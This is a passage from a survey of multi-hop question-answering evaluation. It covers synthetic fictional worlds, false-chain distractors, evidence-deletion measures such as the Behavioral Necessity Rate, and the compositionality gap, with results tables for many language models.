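In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) used PhantomWiki's worlds for training rather than testing. They gave four small open models a search tool and trained them on about 55,000 questions of up to seven hops, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They then tested the models on real benchmarks, where the models had to search each benchmark's own paragraphs. The table gives F1 before and after training, and the knowledge advantage calculated from the models' scores on the two versions of SynthWorlds.

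| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Knowledge advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 to 60.9 | 30.3 to 56.4 | 21.9 to 39.4 | 7.8 to 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.2 to 64.1 | 29.1 to 66.7 | 24.5 to 44.7 | 8.0 to −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8 to 55.8 | 11.5 to 37.5 | 9.4 to 35.9 | 4.8 to 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 36.1 to 47.6 | 21.8 to 42.3 | 17.9 to 27.2 | 7.0 to 8.4 |

The training taught the models no facts about the real world, so their gains on the Wikipedia sets show that scores there depend on skill as well as recall. The skill may be partly trivial, because a model that learns to give short answers in the required format gains F1 without reasoning any better. The size of Llama's improvement on HotpotQA suggests that it had been failing at something basic.

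For comparison, Kabra and colleagues trained the same models on an equal number of real questions from HotpotQA and the single-hop dataset Natural Questions. On the three Wikipedia sets, the smaller Qwen model averaged 56.7 after this training and 52.2 after training on fictional data. But training on real questions increased its knowledge advantage from 8 points to 11, whereas training on fictional data removed it. This result is not clearly general, since the last column shows no clear change for Llama or Phi.

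Invented names do not prevent shortcuts either. In one variant, the questions included added conditions, such as a friend whose hobby is reading. The agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, because a rare hobby was enough to bring up the right article. They stopped splitting questions into steps, so they did worse on real benchmarks.

### Memory as an ability, and references that go out of date

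Answering from memory isn't cheating, and people who use language models mostly want the right answer, wherever it comes from. Memory can also protect a model from errors in its documents. *RAG-Stress* edited one statement in a document so that it supported a false answer, then looked only at questions that each of 15 systems had answered correctly without documents. When told to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken, the systems switched to the false answer in 33 to 41 per cent of cases on HotpotQA, depending on where the statement was in the document. Allowing them to prefer their own knowledge lowered the rate by 11 to 14 points across three datasets.

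A model's score on rewritten passages thus depends partly on whether it follows instructions. Wu and colleagues told their models to answer only from the passage, so a model that gave the real-world answer broke that rule but may still have been able to combine the facts. Wholly invented entities are a cleaner test of that ability because the model has no competing answer to give.

The usual objection to invented names is that they make text harder to understand for reasons unrelated to memory. They can make it read strangely, and they remove hints that real names carry, such as a person's likely nationality. Han and colleagues try to limit the strangeness by matching each invented name to the original in length and capitalisation. SynthWorlds provides the strongest evidence against the objection, because the models it tested did no worse with invented names once they had the right documents.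 The objection is stronger against PhantomWiki, whose template sentences are unlike most human writing.

Knowledge can also lower a model's score on the original datasets. Jenkins and colleagues examined 50 answers marked wrong on MuSiQue questions. In six cases, the dataset had confused two things with the same name, such as Francis Bacon the painter and Francis Bacon the philosopher, which their system had correctly kept apart.

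Out-of-date references cause similar errors, because models have learned newer facts than those in the Wikipedia text that researchers copied in 2017 and 2023. In Lin and colleagues' study, the two older Qwen models named *Dune* as Denis Villeneuve's latest film, and the newer one named *Dune: Part Two*, which was right in 2024 but will be wrong once his next film is out. On FanOutQA's Instagram question, a model loses the point for giving Cristiano Ronaldo's current age. In an evidence-provided test, the model can take the expected answer from the old text, but a closed-book score doesn't distinguish a model that never knew the answer from one whose knowledge is newer than the reference. Fictional worlds avoid this problem because nothing in them changes after researchers generate them.

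## Tests that alter or delete the evidence

Invented names stop a model from recalling an answer, but the model can still find a shortcut in the passages. Researchers test for this by adding false evidence that leads a model using a shortcut to a wrong answer, or by deleting one piece of true evidence and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

### False paragraphs added to HotpotQA

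One HotpotQA question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The intended first hop is to identify the father as Peter Schmeichel. But none of the distractors mentions another IFFHS vote from 1992, so a solver can match "IFFHS" and "1992" and find "World's Best Goalkeeper" without knowing who the father is. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, read 50 bridge questions and found a shortcut of this kind in 26.

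They addressed this with a program that copies the paragraph containing the answer, changes the answer to a similar one ("World's Best Defender"), and replaces the paragraph's title with that of an unrelated article. The true answer remains correct because the copy is about a different subject, but a solver that skips the first hop now has two candidates. With four such copies for each answer paragraph, the exact-match score of a model similar to HotpotQA's 2018 baseline fell from 42.32 to 26.67. In 96.3 per cent of the questions it newly got wrong, its answer included text from a false paragraph.

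The false paragraphs did not lower Llama 2 70B's score when Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested it on 2,000 of these altered questions in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*. The model scored 54.6 F1 with the false paragraphs and 53.9 without them. A copied paragraph has no connection to the rest of the text, so the researchers had GPT-4 write pairs of paragraphs that form a complete false chain of reasoning.

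One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and Adam Dawes created the remake. The false paragraphs describe *Road Blaster*, a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and its 2003 remake by Jonathan Fields. Their only conflict with the question is that the original game's developer is Atari, not Bally Midway, and GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields".

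When false paragraphs were added to the questions' evidence, GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 F1 and Llama 2 70B from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 7 points with two false paragraphs and 14 with four. False paragraphs that formed a complete reasoning chain hurt the three open models more than unconnected ones did, but GPT-3.5 showed no such difference.

Some of the false chains arguably lead to acceptable answers. One question asks about the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. A false paragraph says that they played playoff games at another arena, but home playoff games are also home games. Five people averaged 70.6 per cent on 49 of the altered questions, although they saw only the relevant sentences and chose from four or five options. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the false paragraphs don't affect people, but the study can't show this because nobody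 in it answered the same questions without them.

### CRiT-QA: false chains and altered facts

Yun and colleagues combined false chains with changed facts. They started from MuSiQue because its questions come with sub-questions and intermediate answers, which a language model can turn into a chain of subject, relation and object.

The language model then replaces every answer in the chain with an invented one and rewrites the gold paragraphs to match, without changing the question. A solver would still have to say who succeeded the first President of Namibia, but the paragraphs might now name that president as "Tomas Ileka" and his successor as "Ravo Munde" (illustrative names).

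Finally, the model writes one false chain for each hop, departing from the true chain there by changing the relation. One chain might follow Namibia's first prime minister instead of its first president, and another might name someone who advised Ileka instead of succeeding him. The false answers have the same type as the true ones, so a solver can't pick the right person just by looking for a person. The solver receives the rewritten gold paragraphs and a short paragraph for each false step.

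The table shows how scores changed as the researchers added each difficulty. Models had instructions to use only the supplied text.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B, exact match | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact match | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 34.96 | 47.36 | 59.08 | 73.99 |
| Gold paragraphs with altered facts | 24.77 | 31.18 | 50.86 | 62.02 |
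| Altered facts and false chains | 19.30 | 25.20 | 47.74 | 57.33 |
| Question only | 0.00 | 1.27 | 0.00 | 1.74 |

The paper's main comparison of ten models gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an exact match score of 44.27 on the full task instead of 47.74, and doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is probably the one to use, because it equals the average of Gemini's scores by number of hops, weighted by the number of questions of each length in MuSiQue's development set.

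| Model (exact match) | Original MuSiQue | CRiT-QA | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.08 | 44.27 | 44.89 | 45.13 | 40.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.86 | 40.25 | 43.52 | 39.74 | 31.11 |
| GPT-4o | 47.66 | 39.59 | 43.84 | 36.71 | 31.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.96 | 19.30 | 22.80 | 16.97 | 12.84 |

Scores mostly fall as the number of hops increases, but four-hop questions also come with four false chains, compared with two for two-hop questions. The decline could therefore come from the longer reasoning chain or from the larger number of false ones.

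For both models in the first table, altering the facts lowered scores more than adding false chains did. With the lower figure, Gemini lost 6.6 points from the false chains and 8.2 from the altered facts. Unfamiliar names probably don't fully explain this, since models given the right documents did no worse with the consistently invented names of *SynthWorlds*. CRiT-QA's questions, by contrast, keep real subjects such as Namibia, so the altered text may contradict what a model remembers about them. The rewriting may also have made some passages unclear or inconsistent, and the paper doesn't describe any human checks.

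Lower scores with false chains show that a test has become harder, but they don't show that the models were taking shortcuts before. A model could follow every hop of the original question and still mistake an adviser for a successor when the text mentions both. Researchers have to remove a piece of evidence to find out whether a model needed it.

### Deleting one link at a time

Tao and colleagues ask a model each question with all the evidence and then again with the evidence for one hop deleted, once for every hop. From the results they calculate the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), which is, among questions the model answers correctly, the share of deletions that make it fail:

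BNR = (1 / |I⁺|) × Σᵢ [ (1 / |Hᵢ|) × Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ) ]

I⁺ is the set of questions that the model answers correctly with all the evidence, and Hᵢ is the set of hops in question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop h, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum counts the deletions that make the model's answer to a question wrong. Dividing it by the number of hops gives each question equal weight.

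Suppose a model answers four MuSiQue questions with the following results, which are invented.

| Question | Hops | Correct with all evidence? | Deletions that make the model fail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? | 2 | Yes | The paragraph on his successor | 1/2 |
| What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | 3 | Yes | The paragraph on Giles's death | 1/3 |
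| When did Napoleon occupy the city where Marie Antoinette's mother died? (shortened) | 4 | Yes | None | 0 |
| When did Malakoff's captors reach the region where Philipsburg lies? | 4 | No | Not counted | |

The BNR is (1/2 + 1/3 + 0) / 3, or 27.8 per cent. The model in this example can produce from memory that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that the currency there is the pound, so it needs only the paragraph on Giles's death. It can answer the question about Marie Antoinette's mother entirely from memory.

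A model might also fail after a deletion simply because the text has changed. As a control, the researchers deleted a similar amount of background text and left the gold evidence in place.

They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 MuSiQue questions and on 300 questions from each of four other sets. Two of those four sets already contained false chains. One was a sample of Bhuiya and colleagues' altered HotpotQA questions, and the other came from *FalseCoTQA* (2025), which adds false chains to MuSiQue questions. The table gives the three models' average in per cent.

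| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, all evidence | Accuracy, background deleted | Accuracy, one link deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| *FalseCoTQA* | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| HotpotQA with false chains | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On the three standard datasets, deleting background text made almost no difference, so the drop after deleting a link comes from losing that evidence. The drop is small, since the models still answered correctly after about 73 per cent of link deletions on MuSiQue and 83 per cent on the other two. The models had similar BNRs, between 25.2 and 28.9 per cent on MuSiQue.

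The last row also suggests that false chains of the 2024 kind no longer mislead models much, since the three averaged 87.8 per cent with those chains in the text. The researchers didn't test the same questions without the false chains, so they can't say exactly how much the chains still lower scores.

### Why the right answer survives

*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) examined 700 HotpotQA questions and found that for 502 of them, exactly one of the two gold paragraphs contains the answer, so the answer remains in the text when the other is deleted. One question asks what government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in a film. A model without the paragraph on the film can still find the only government post in the text.

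This alone can't explain a BNR as low as HotpotQA's. If a model failed exactly when it lost the paragraph containing the answer, those 502 questions would each contribute 50 per cent, and the BNR over all 700 would be at least 36 per cent, more than twice the observed 16.6. The models must therefore often have answered correctly without the sentences containing the answer. On comparison questions, they could choose between the two names in the question.

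The deletions were also milder on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Tao and colleagues deleted a whole gold paragraph on MuSiQue, but only the supporting sentences from one article on these two datasets. The remaining sentences in that article's paragraph may have been enough to identify the bridge entity. The lower BNR on these datasets is therefore not clear evidence that their questions need less reasoning than MuSiQue's.

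Models can also fill gaps in the evidence from memory. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), researchers deleted the evidence for a claim over several rounds and found that a model's verdict often stayed the same. They compared the model's internal activations with those it produced when given only the claim. As they deleted more evidence, the activations moved toward the claim-only ones, though on one dataset the alignment measure rose only from 0.427 to 0.456.

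BNR also depends on whether a model can decline to answer. Tao and colleagues' prompt asks for an answer based only on the passages and gives no option to decline, so a model that is missing a link is expected to give its best guess. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) instead trains models to abstain when they have only one of two necessary facts. A model that abstained in this way would have a BNR near 100 per cent without being any better at combining facts.

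A low BNR thus shows that a model didn't need a passage, not that it can't reason or didn't reason. As in the disconnected-reasoning test of 2020, a model gets no credit for remembering a deleted fact and connecting it to the remaining passages. Models with more knowledge will tend to have lower BNRs, so the measure is more useful for judging datasets than for ranking models.

### Why papers report different scores for the same dataset

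The three models in this audit averaged 87.4 per cent on MuSiQue, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.08 in Yun and colleagues' test. Newer models account for only part of the gap. The table compares the scores of models that received the evidence.

| Model | Tested by | Marking | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yun and colleagues | Exact match | 63.7 | 68.7 | 47.7 |
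| GPT-4o | Tao and colleagues | Language model | | | 62.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yun and colleagues | Exact match | 64.2 | 68.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yun and colleagues | Exact match | 66.3 | 73.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Tao and colleagues | Language model | 80.7 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Tao and colleagues | Language model | 82.3 | 88.7 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Tao and colleagues | Language model | 80.7 | 89.7 | 88.7 |

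GPT-4o scored 15 points higher in Tao and colleagues' test than in Yun and colleagues', although the task was harder. Yun and colleagues gave it only MuSiQue's gold paragraphs, while Tao and colleagues included the distractors. The most likely reason for the higher score is the marking, since GPT-4o's F1 in Yun and colleagues' test was 63.7, 16 points above its exact match. Tao and colleagues had a language model mark the answers and told it to accept paraphrases, aliases and harmless extra words.

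The questions also differed. Yun and colleagues used the whole development set, while GPT-4o's 62.6 comes from 353 questions that have a rebuilt version in *REALHOP*. *REALHOP* kept a question only if its rebuilt version passed the researchers' checks, which probably removed some faulty questions. On a sample of 73 questions, with known defects also removed by hand, GPT-4o scored 71.2. Its score on "MuSiQue" is therefore 48, 63 or 71 per cent, depending on the test.

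MuSiQue looks the hardest of the three datasets when answers are marked by exact match, but all three models in the later audit scored lowest on HotpotQA. Scores from different papers can show that one model is better than another only if the passages, questions and marking are the same.

### Rebuilding MuSiQue so that each link matters

Tao and colleagues used what they learned from the audit to rebuild the 790 MuSiQue questions. They made three changes.

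One test replaced the names in the question, the facts and the answer with invented ones, so that a model couldn't recall the answer. It kept the original passages and used a language model to add sentences with the new facts. Unlike CRiT-QA's questions, the new questions ask about invented people, so the text doesn't contradict what the model knows about real people.

They also split some facts across two sentences. For instance, one sentence would list the manuscript *Winter Letters* as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another would give Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. A reader would have to combine the two to learn that the museum displays the manuscript.

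Finally, they added complete false chains that cover every hop. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum, while Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. A solver who needs the son's manuscript can't just look for a museum and has to notice which relative wrote which work.

On the rebuilt questions, the models' BNR rose from 27.4 to 94.4 per cent. Accuracy fell, but only to between 68.5 and 83.5 per cent, and the gap between the best and worst model widened from 2.6 to 15.0 points. The rise in BNR was slightly larger (66.6 to 69.7 points, against 65.5 to 68.7) when the researchers counted only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so it is not a side effect of losing the easy questions. Two people checked 100 of the rebuilt questions, with a third settling disagreements, and found 98 sound.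 In the other two, a pronoun referred to the wrong thing.

Between 64 and 70 per cent of the wrong answers exactly matched the answer at the end of a false chain. Most errors therefore came from failing to check a relation, for example by mistaking a nephew for a son. This is better evidence of how the models failed than the drop in accuracy alone.

### Which change did the work

The researchers tested the changes separately on the 73 questions without known defects. They used strict false chains, which break the required relation only at the hop they target, and flexible ones, which may break it at a later hop. The accuracy given for earlier models is an average over six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The current models are the three from the audit.

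| Version of the questions | Accuracy, earlier models | Accuracy, current models | BNR, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and split facts | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with flexible false chains | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with strict false chains | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, with both | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Invented answers inflate the BNR of 57.9 without false chains. Each answer is a new name that should appear only in the evidence for the last hop, so no model can give it once that evidence is removed. This guarantees a BNR of at least 1/2 for a two-hop question, 1/3 for three hops and 1/4 for four. The sample has 39, 23 and 11 questions of these lengths, so the BNR would be about 41 per cent even if the models never needed any earlier link.

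The remaining 17 points come from the earlier links, which could have contributed up to 59. When an earlier link was deleted, the models therefore failed only about 29 per cent of the time without false chains, compared with about 85 per cent with both kinds of false chain. Without false chains, they could usually skip the link because the text had just one plausible candidate, the same weakness Min and colleagues found in HotpotQA. Inventing names prevents the models from answering from memory, and adding false chains makes the connecting hops necessary.

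A deletion can also leave a false chain as the only complete one in the text, and the model may then follow it to a wrong answer. Such an error still shows that the model needed the deleted evidence to tell the true chain from the false one.

The accuracy column shows that the three current models still answered more than four in five questions correctly when the questions had invented names and rival chains at every hop. They nearly always failed when a link was missing. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions fell from 71.2 to 16.4 per cent. The current models can therefore combine two to four facts, and the BNRs on the original datasets were low because most of those questions didn't require it.

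### Traces that editing leaves

In *ChainCheck*, Han and colleagues studied programs that judge whether a set of passages is enough to answer a question. These programs need insufficient sets to train on. Because a simple classifier can detect when a passage has been deleted, the researchers instead changed a name to break the chain between passages. In the Namibia example, the first paragraph would still name Nujoma as the first president, but the second would say that Pohamba succeeded someone else.

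A program could recognize this set by detecting either the mismatched names or signs of editing in the second paragraph. To separate the two, the researchers made another version with the new name in both paragraphs, so the text is edited but the chain is intact. A program that only follows the chain should rate this version as highly as the original.

On 324 MuSiQue questions, the trained programs rated the original above the edited but intact version 81 to 94 per cent of the time, where indifference would give 50. The simplest program had been almost perfect at telling originals from broken sets, but it preferred the intact edited chain to the broken one only 47.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

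Another test, on 2,214 HotpotQA questions, shows that a high score may need little reasoning. One scorer used a small language model to rate how probable each passage's wording was, taking each passage separately. It still ranked the original set above the broken one 99.7 per cent of the time. On the same questions, programs given all the passages scored between 73.2 and 99.8 per cent.

Some untrained language models responded more to the broken chain than to the editing, but the pattern varied by model and dataset. The researchers' main untrained judge showed it on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA but did not show it reliably on 2,276 separate HotpotQA questions. The researchers conclude that none of their measurements establishes multi-hop reasoning, because even checking that the same name appears in two places gets a perfect score on their strictest measure.

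These programs judged passages and didn't answer questions, so their scores don't carry over directly to the answering tests. In *REALHOP*, a model might find the evidence more easily by spotting the sentences added to a passage and ignoring the rest. But *REALHOP* adds the false facts in the same way as the true ones, so the model would still have to work out which chain fits the question.

CRiT-QA is more likely to give away its false paragraphs through their style, because its gold paragraphs are rewritten Wikipedia text, while a language model wrote the false ones from scratch. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this risk. If models used such cues, their scores on CRiT-QA are too high, and the false chains would mislead them more without the cues than the results suggest.

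### Longer documents and the strongest models

Tao and colleagues applied the same method to FRAMES, the set of questions over whole Wikipedia articles. FRAMES doesn't mark its hops, so a language model proposed a chain for each question and quoted the evidence for each step. On the 81 questions the researchers kept, the three models' accuracy was between 97.5 and 98.8 per cent, and the BNR was only 6.6 to 8.1 per cent. After rebuilding, accuracy fell to between 68.4 and 86.0 per cent, and the BNR rose to about 89 per cent.

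The BNR on the original questions is very low partly because the articles are long and can state a fact more than once. The deletion removed the quoted passage and other text that named the same pair of entities, but the researchers note that there may still have been other ways to reach the answer. The proposed chains may also have included steps that a solver doesn't need.

The long-context version has 216 questions about invented facts scattered through documents of 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Its tasks are modelled on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers gave 16 models the original and new questions, each with four options. The wrong options in the new version are the ends of false chains. The researchers also asked the new questions three times without options. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the models.

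| Model | Original, four options | Rebuilt, four options | Rebuilt, no options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 94.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 | 75.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8 | 79.6 | 52.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1 | 50.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2 | 38.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 62.5 | 35.2 | 26.4 |

The gap between the best and worst scores among the 16 models grew from 13.9 to 59.2 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first on the original questions and twelfth on the rebuilt ones without options.

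An experiment with random deletions suggests why the original questions separated models so poorly. The researchers deleted a continuous fifth of each document, at three different places in turn. If a question depended on a single passage, a model that had answered it correctly before the cuts would get it right all three times in about 51 per cent of cases (0.8³). On 100 original questions, the three audited models got all three right in 75 to 82 per cent of cases. They evidently had other ways to reach the answer, including guessing among four options. Such a cut lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the 216 original questions and by 11 to 24 points on the rebuilt ones.

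The wide gap on the rebuilt questions reflects more than the difficulty of combining facts. The three audited models scored between 68.5 and 83.5 per cent on the rebuilt MuSiQue, but at most about 41 per cent on the long version without options. The questions differ, but both sets contain invented names and false chains, so most of the additional difficulty probably comes from having to find the facts in a very long text.

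Claude Opus 5 achieved the best result of any leading model in these studies, though stronger models have come out since. It found scattered facts about invented people in documents as long as several novels, kept the true chain apart from false ones, and gave the right name without multiple-choice options more than four times in five. The researchers measured BNR on the long version only for the three weaker models, where it was between 96.5 and 98.1 per cent. These figures cover only the questions that those models answered correctly, about 60 to 90 of the 216.

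## Records of the individual steps, in one pass and with search

Deleting a passage can show that a model needed it, but not what the model did with it. To learn more, researchers ask the model each part of a question separately, look for intermediate results in its internal activations, or log the searches it runs. When the final answer is wrong, such records can also show where the attempt failed.

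### Right answers to questions whose parts a system fails

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested whether systems that answer a multi-hop question correctly can also answer its parts. They took 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA's development set and used a program to split each into two sub-questions. Annotators then corrected the sub-questions and dropped questions that didn't need several hops. One example is the question of what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. Its sub-questions are which film that is (*End of Days*) and what year the band performed a promo for *End of Days* (1999).

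Three leading systems of the time, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, answered each whole question and both of its parts. The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 questions with each outcome, scored by exact match.

| Whole question | Parts | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Right | Only the first right | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Right | Only the second right | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
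| Right | Both wrong | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Wrong | Both right | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 37.0 | 33.9 | 43.2 |

The systems got at least one part wrong in 49.8 to 60.4 per cent of the questions they answered correctly. Exact match overstates these failures because it counts "1986 to 2013" as wrong when the reference is "from 1986 to 2013". With a looser match, the rates fall to 38 to 49 per cent.

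In the most common of these failures, a system answered the second part correctly but not the first. For the Guns N' Roses question, a system named the wrong Schwarzenegger film, *True Lies*, but still correctly answered 1999, probably because the year appears near the band's name in the text. Min and colleagues had inferred this kind of shortcut from their single-paragraph model. But a shortcut can't explain why systems sometimes got the whole question right and its second part wrong, because both have the same answer. The systems had trained on long questions and may have handled short ones badly, so failing on a part is imperfect evidence of how a system answered the whole question.

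### The compositionality gap

The fifth row of the table contains the opposite failure, in which a system answers both parts correctly and the whole question wrongly. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. It is a share of the questions whose parts the model knows:

compositionality gap = (every part right, whole question wrong) / (every part right)

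Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions with the following results, which are invented.

| | Whole question right | Whole question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| At least one part wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The compositionality gap is 24/60, or 40 per cent. Tang and colleagues' failure rate, calculated from the same table, is 10/46, or 22 per cent. A benchmark would report only the accuracy of 46 per cent, and neither figure can be calculated from that alone.

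For the three systems of 2020, the gap is between 9 and 18 per cent. These systems were given the paragraphs, whereas the GPT-3 models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models, also from memory. They used 100 examples of each of four tasks: translating a word's antonym into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country where a park lies, and giving the birth year of a book's author. The prompt contained ten solved examples without working. The gap fell from 72 per cent for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39 per cent for the largest (405 billion). Most of the improvement came among the smaller models, and the 405-billion model did no better than the 70-billion one.

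Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, had smaller gaps. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o. Written steps are the most likely reason for both improvements, but the o4-mini result is hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't published how the model differs from GPT-4o.

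### Two hops without written steps

A model that has to answer immediately must find the bridge entity and use it without writing it down, which researchers call latent reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 41 models could do this. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" often occur together in text, and a model could give the right answer from that association alone.

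The researchers tried to remove such questions. They kept a question only if its starting entity and its answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. During testing, they also discarded any question that a model still answered correctly with the starting entity or the bridge description blanked out, for example when "the person" replaced Johansson's name in the Olympics question. The resulting dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions. The score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly among those whose two parts it answers correctly when asked separately, so it equals 100 per cent minus the compositionality gap.

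GPT-4o scored 7.6 per cent when it had to answer directly and 92.8 per cent when it could write out its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without written steps, scored 8.4 per cent. GPT-4o correctly answered 84.5 per cent of the questions whose bridge entity was a country, but only 5.7 per cent of those whose bridge entity was a year.

The overall figure therefore mostly reflects questions with a year as the bridge, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232, or 96 per cent, because the document filter removed most of the others. Only 166 have a country as the bridge. It seems that the models of 2024 could combine two facts from memory without writing out the steps in some cases and hardly at all in others. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because training text presents facts about countries together more often.

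Without the filters, average scores on a dataset with the same mix of question types were about three times as high. The researchers also found that in 85 per cent of the celebrity questions of Press and colleagues, the celebrity and the answer occur together in a single training collection. This doesn't prove that GPT-3 used the association, but if it did, the true compositionality gap was wider than the measured one.

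A model can also reach a right answer without any visible intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which converts a model's activations at each layer into the words they most resemble. When the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 correctly translated an antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, so the model seems to have gone straight from the film to the year. The model wasn't much more accurate on tasks where the intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.22). The lens can miss information that a model stores in another form, so the director's absence is only suggestive, although a second decoding method gave similar results.

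Most tests on HotpotQA and MuSiQue let the model write out its steps, which allowed 2024 models to combine nearly any two facts they knew. A prompt that demands only the answer tests a different ability, at which models are much weaker, so a score means little without the prompt.

### Four hops with every step marked

Longer questions let researchers see which step fails. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends MuSiQue's two-hop questions to four hops, at least one of which requires a calculation. People checked 967 of these questions. In one, the solver identifies George Bernard Shaw as the author of *Candida* and Ireland as his country, works out that seven candidates can form 35 committees of three, and then picks the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, Fine Gael, from four options.

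The researchers tested each model on the whole questions and on each of the four steps. For each step, they filled in the correct results of the earlier steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answer only | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, written steps | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
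| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer only | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, written steps | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answer only | 89.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, written steps | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 72.6 |

In the question-by-question records, models averaged only about 60 per cent on whole questions when they got every step right, a compositionality gap of about 40 per cent. Average accuracies hide this gap because models also got some whole questions right after failing a step, helped by the four answer options. Without written working, GPT-5.4's accuracies on the four steps multiply to 42 per cent, a little less than its 49 per cent on whole questions, which would wrongly suggest that it failed only because it lacked facts.

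Writing out the steps raised accuracy by 21.9 points on questions where the models had answered every step correctly, but did not raise it where they had failed three of the steps. It thus helped the models use facts they could already recall, but did not supply missing ones.

The fourth step was the hardest for every model. Gu, Tong and colleagues attribute this partly to errors carried along the chain. Models failed the fourth step 33.0 per cent of the time when they relied on their own earlier answers, and 28.3 per cent of the time when they were given the correct ones. Carried errors therefore account for less than five percentage points, and most of the difficulty is in the step itself. Finding an Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 takes a subtraction and knowledge of when several parties began, which is arguably two hops counted as one.

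### Overlooked evidence and the weakest link

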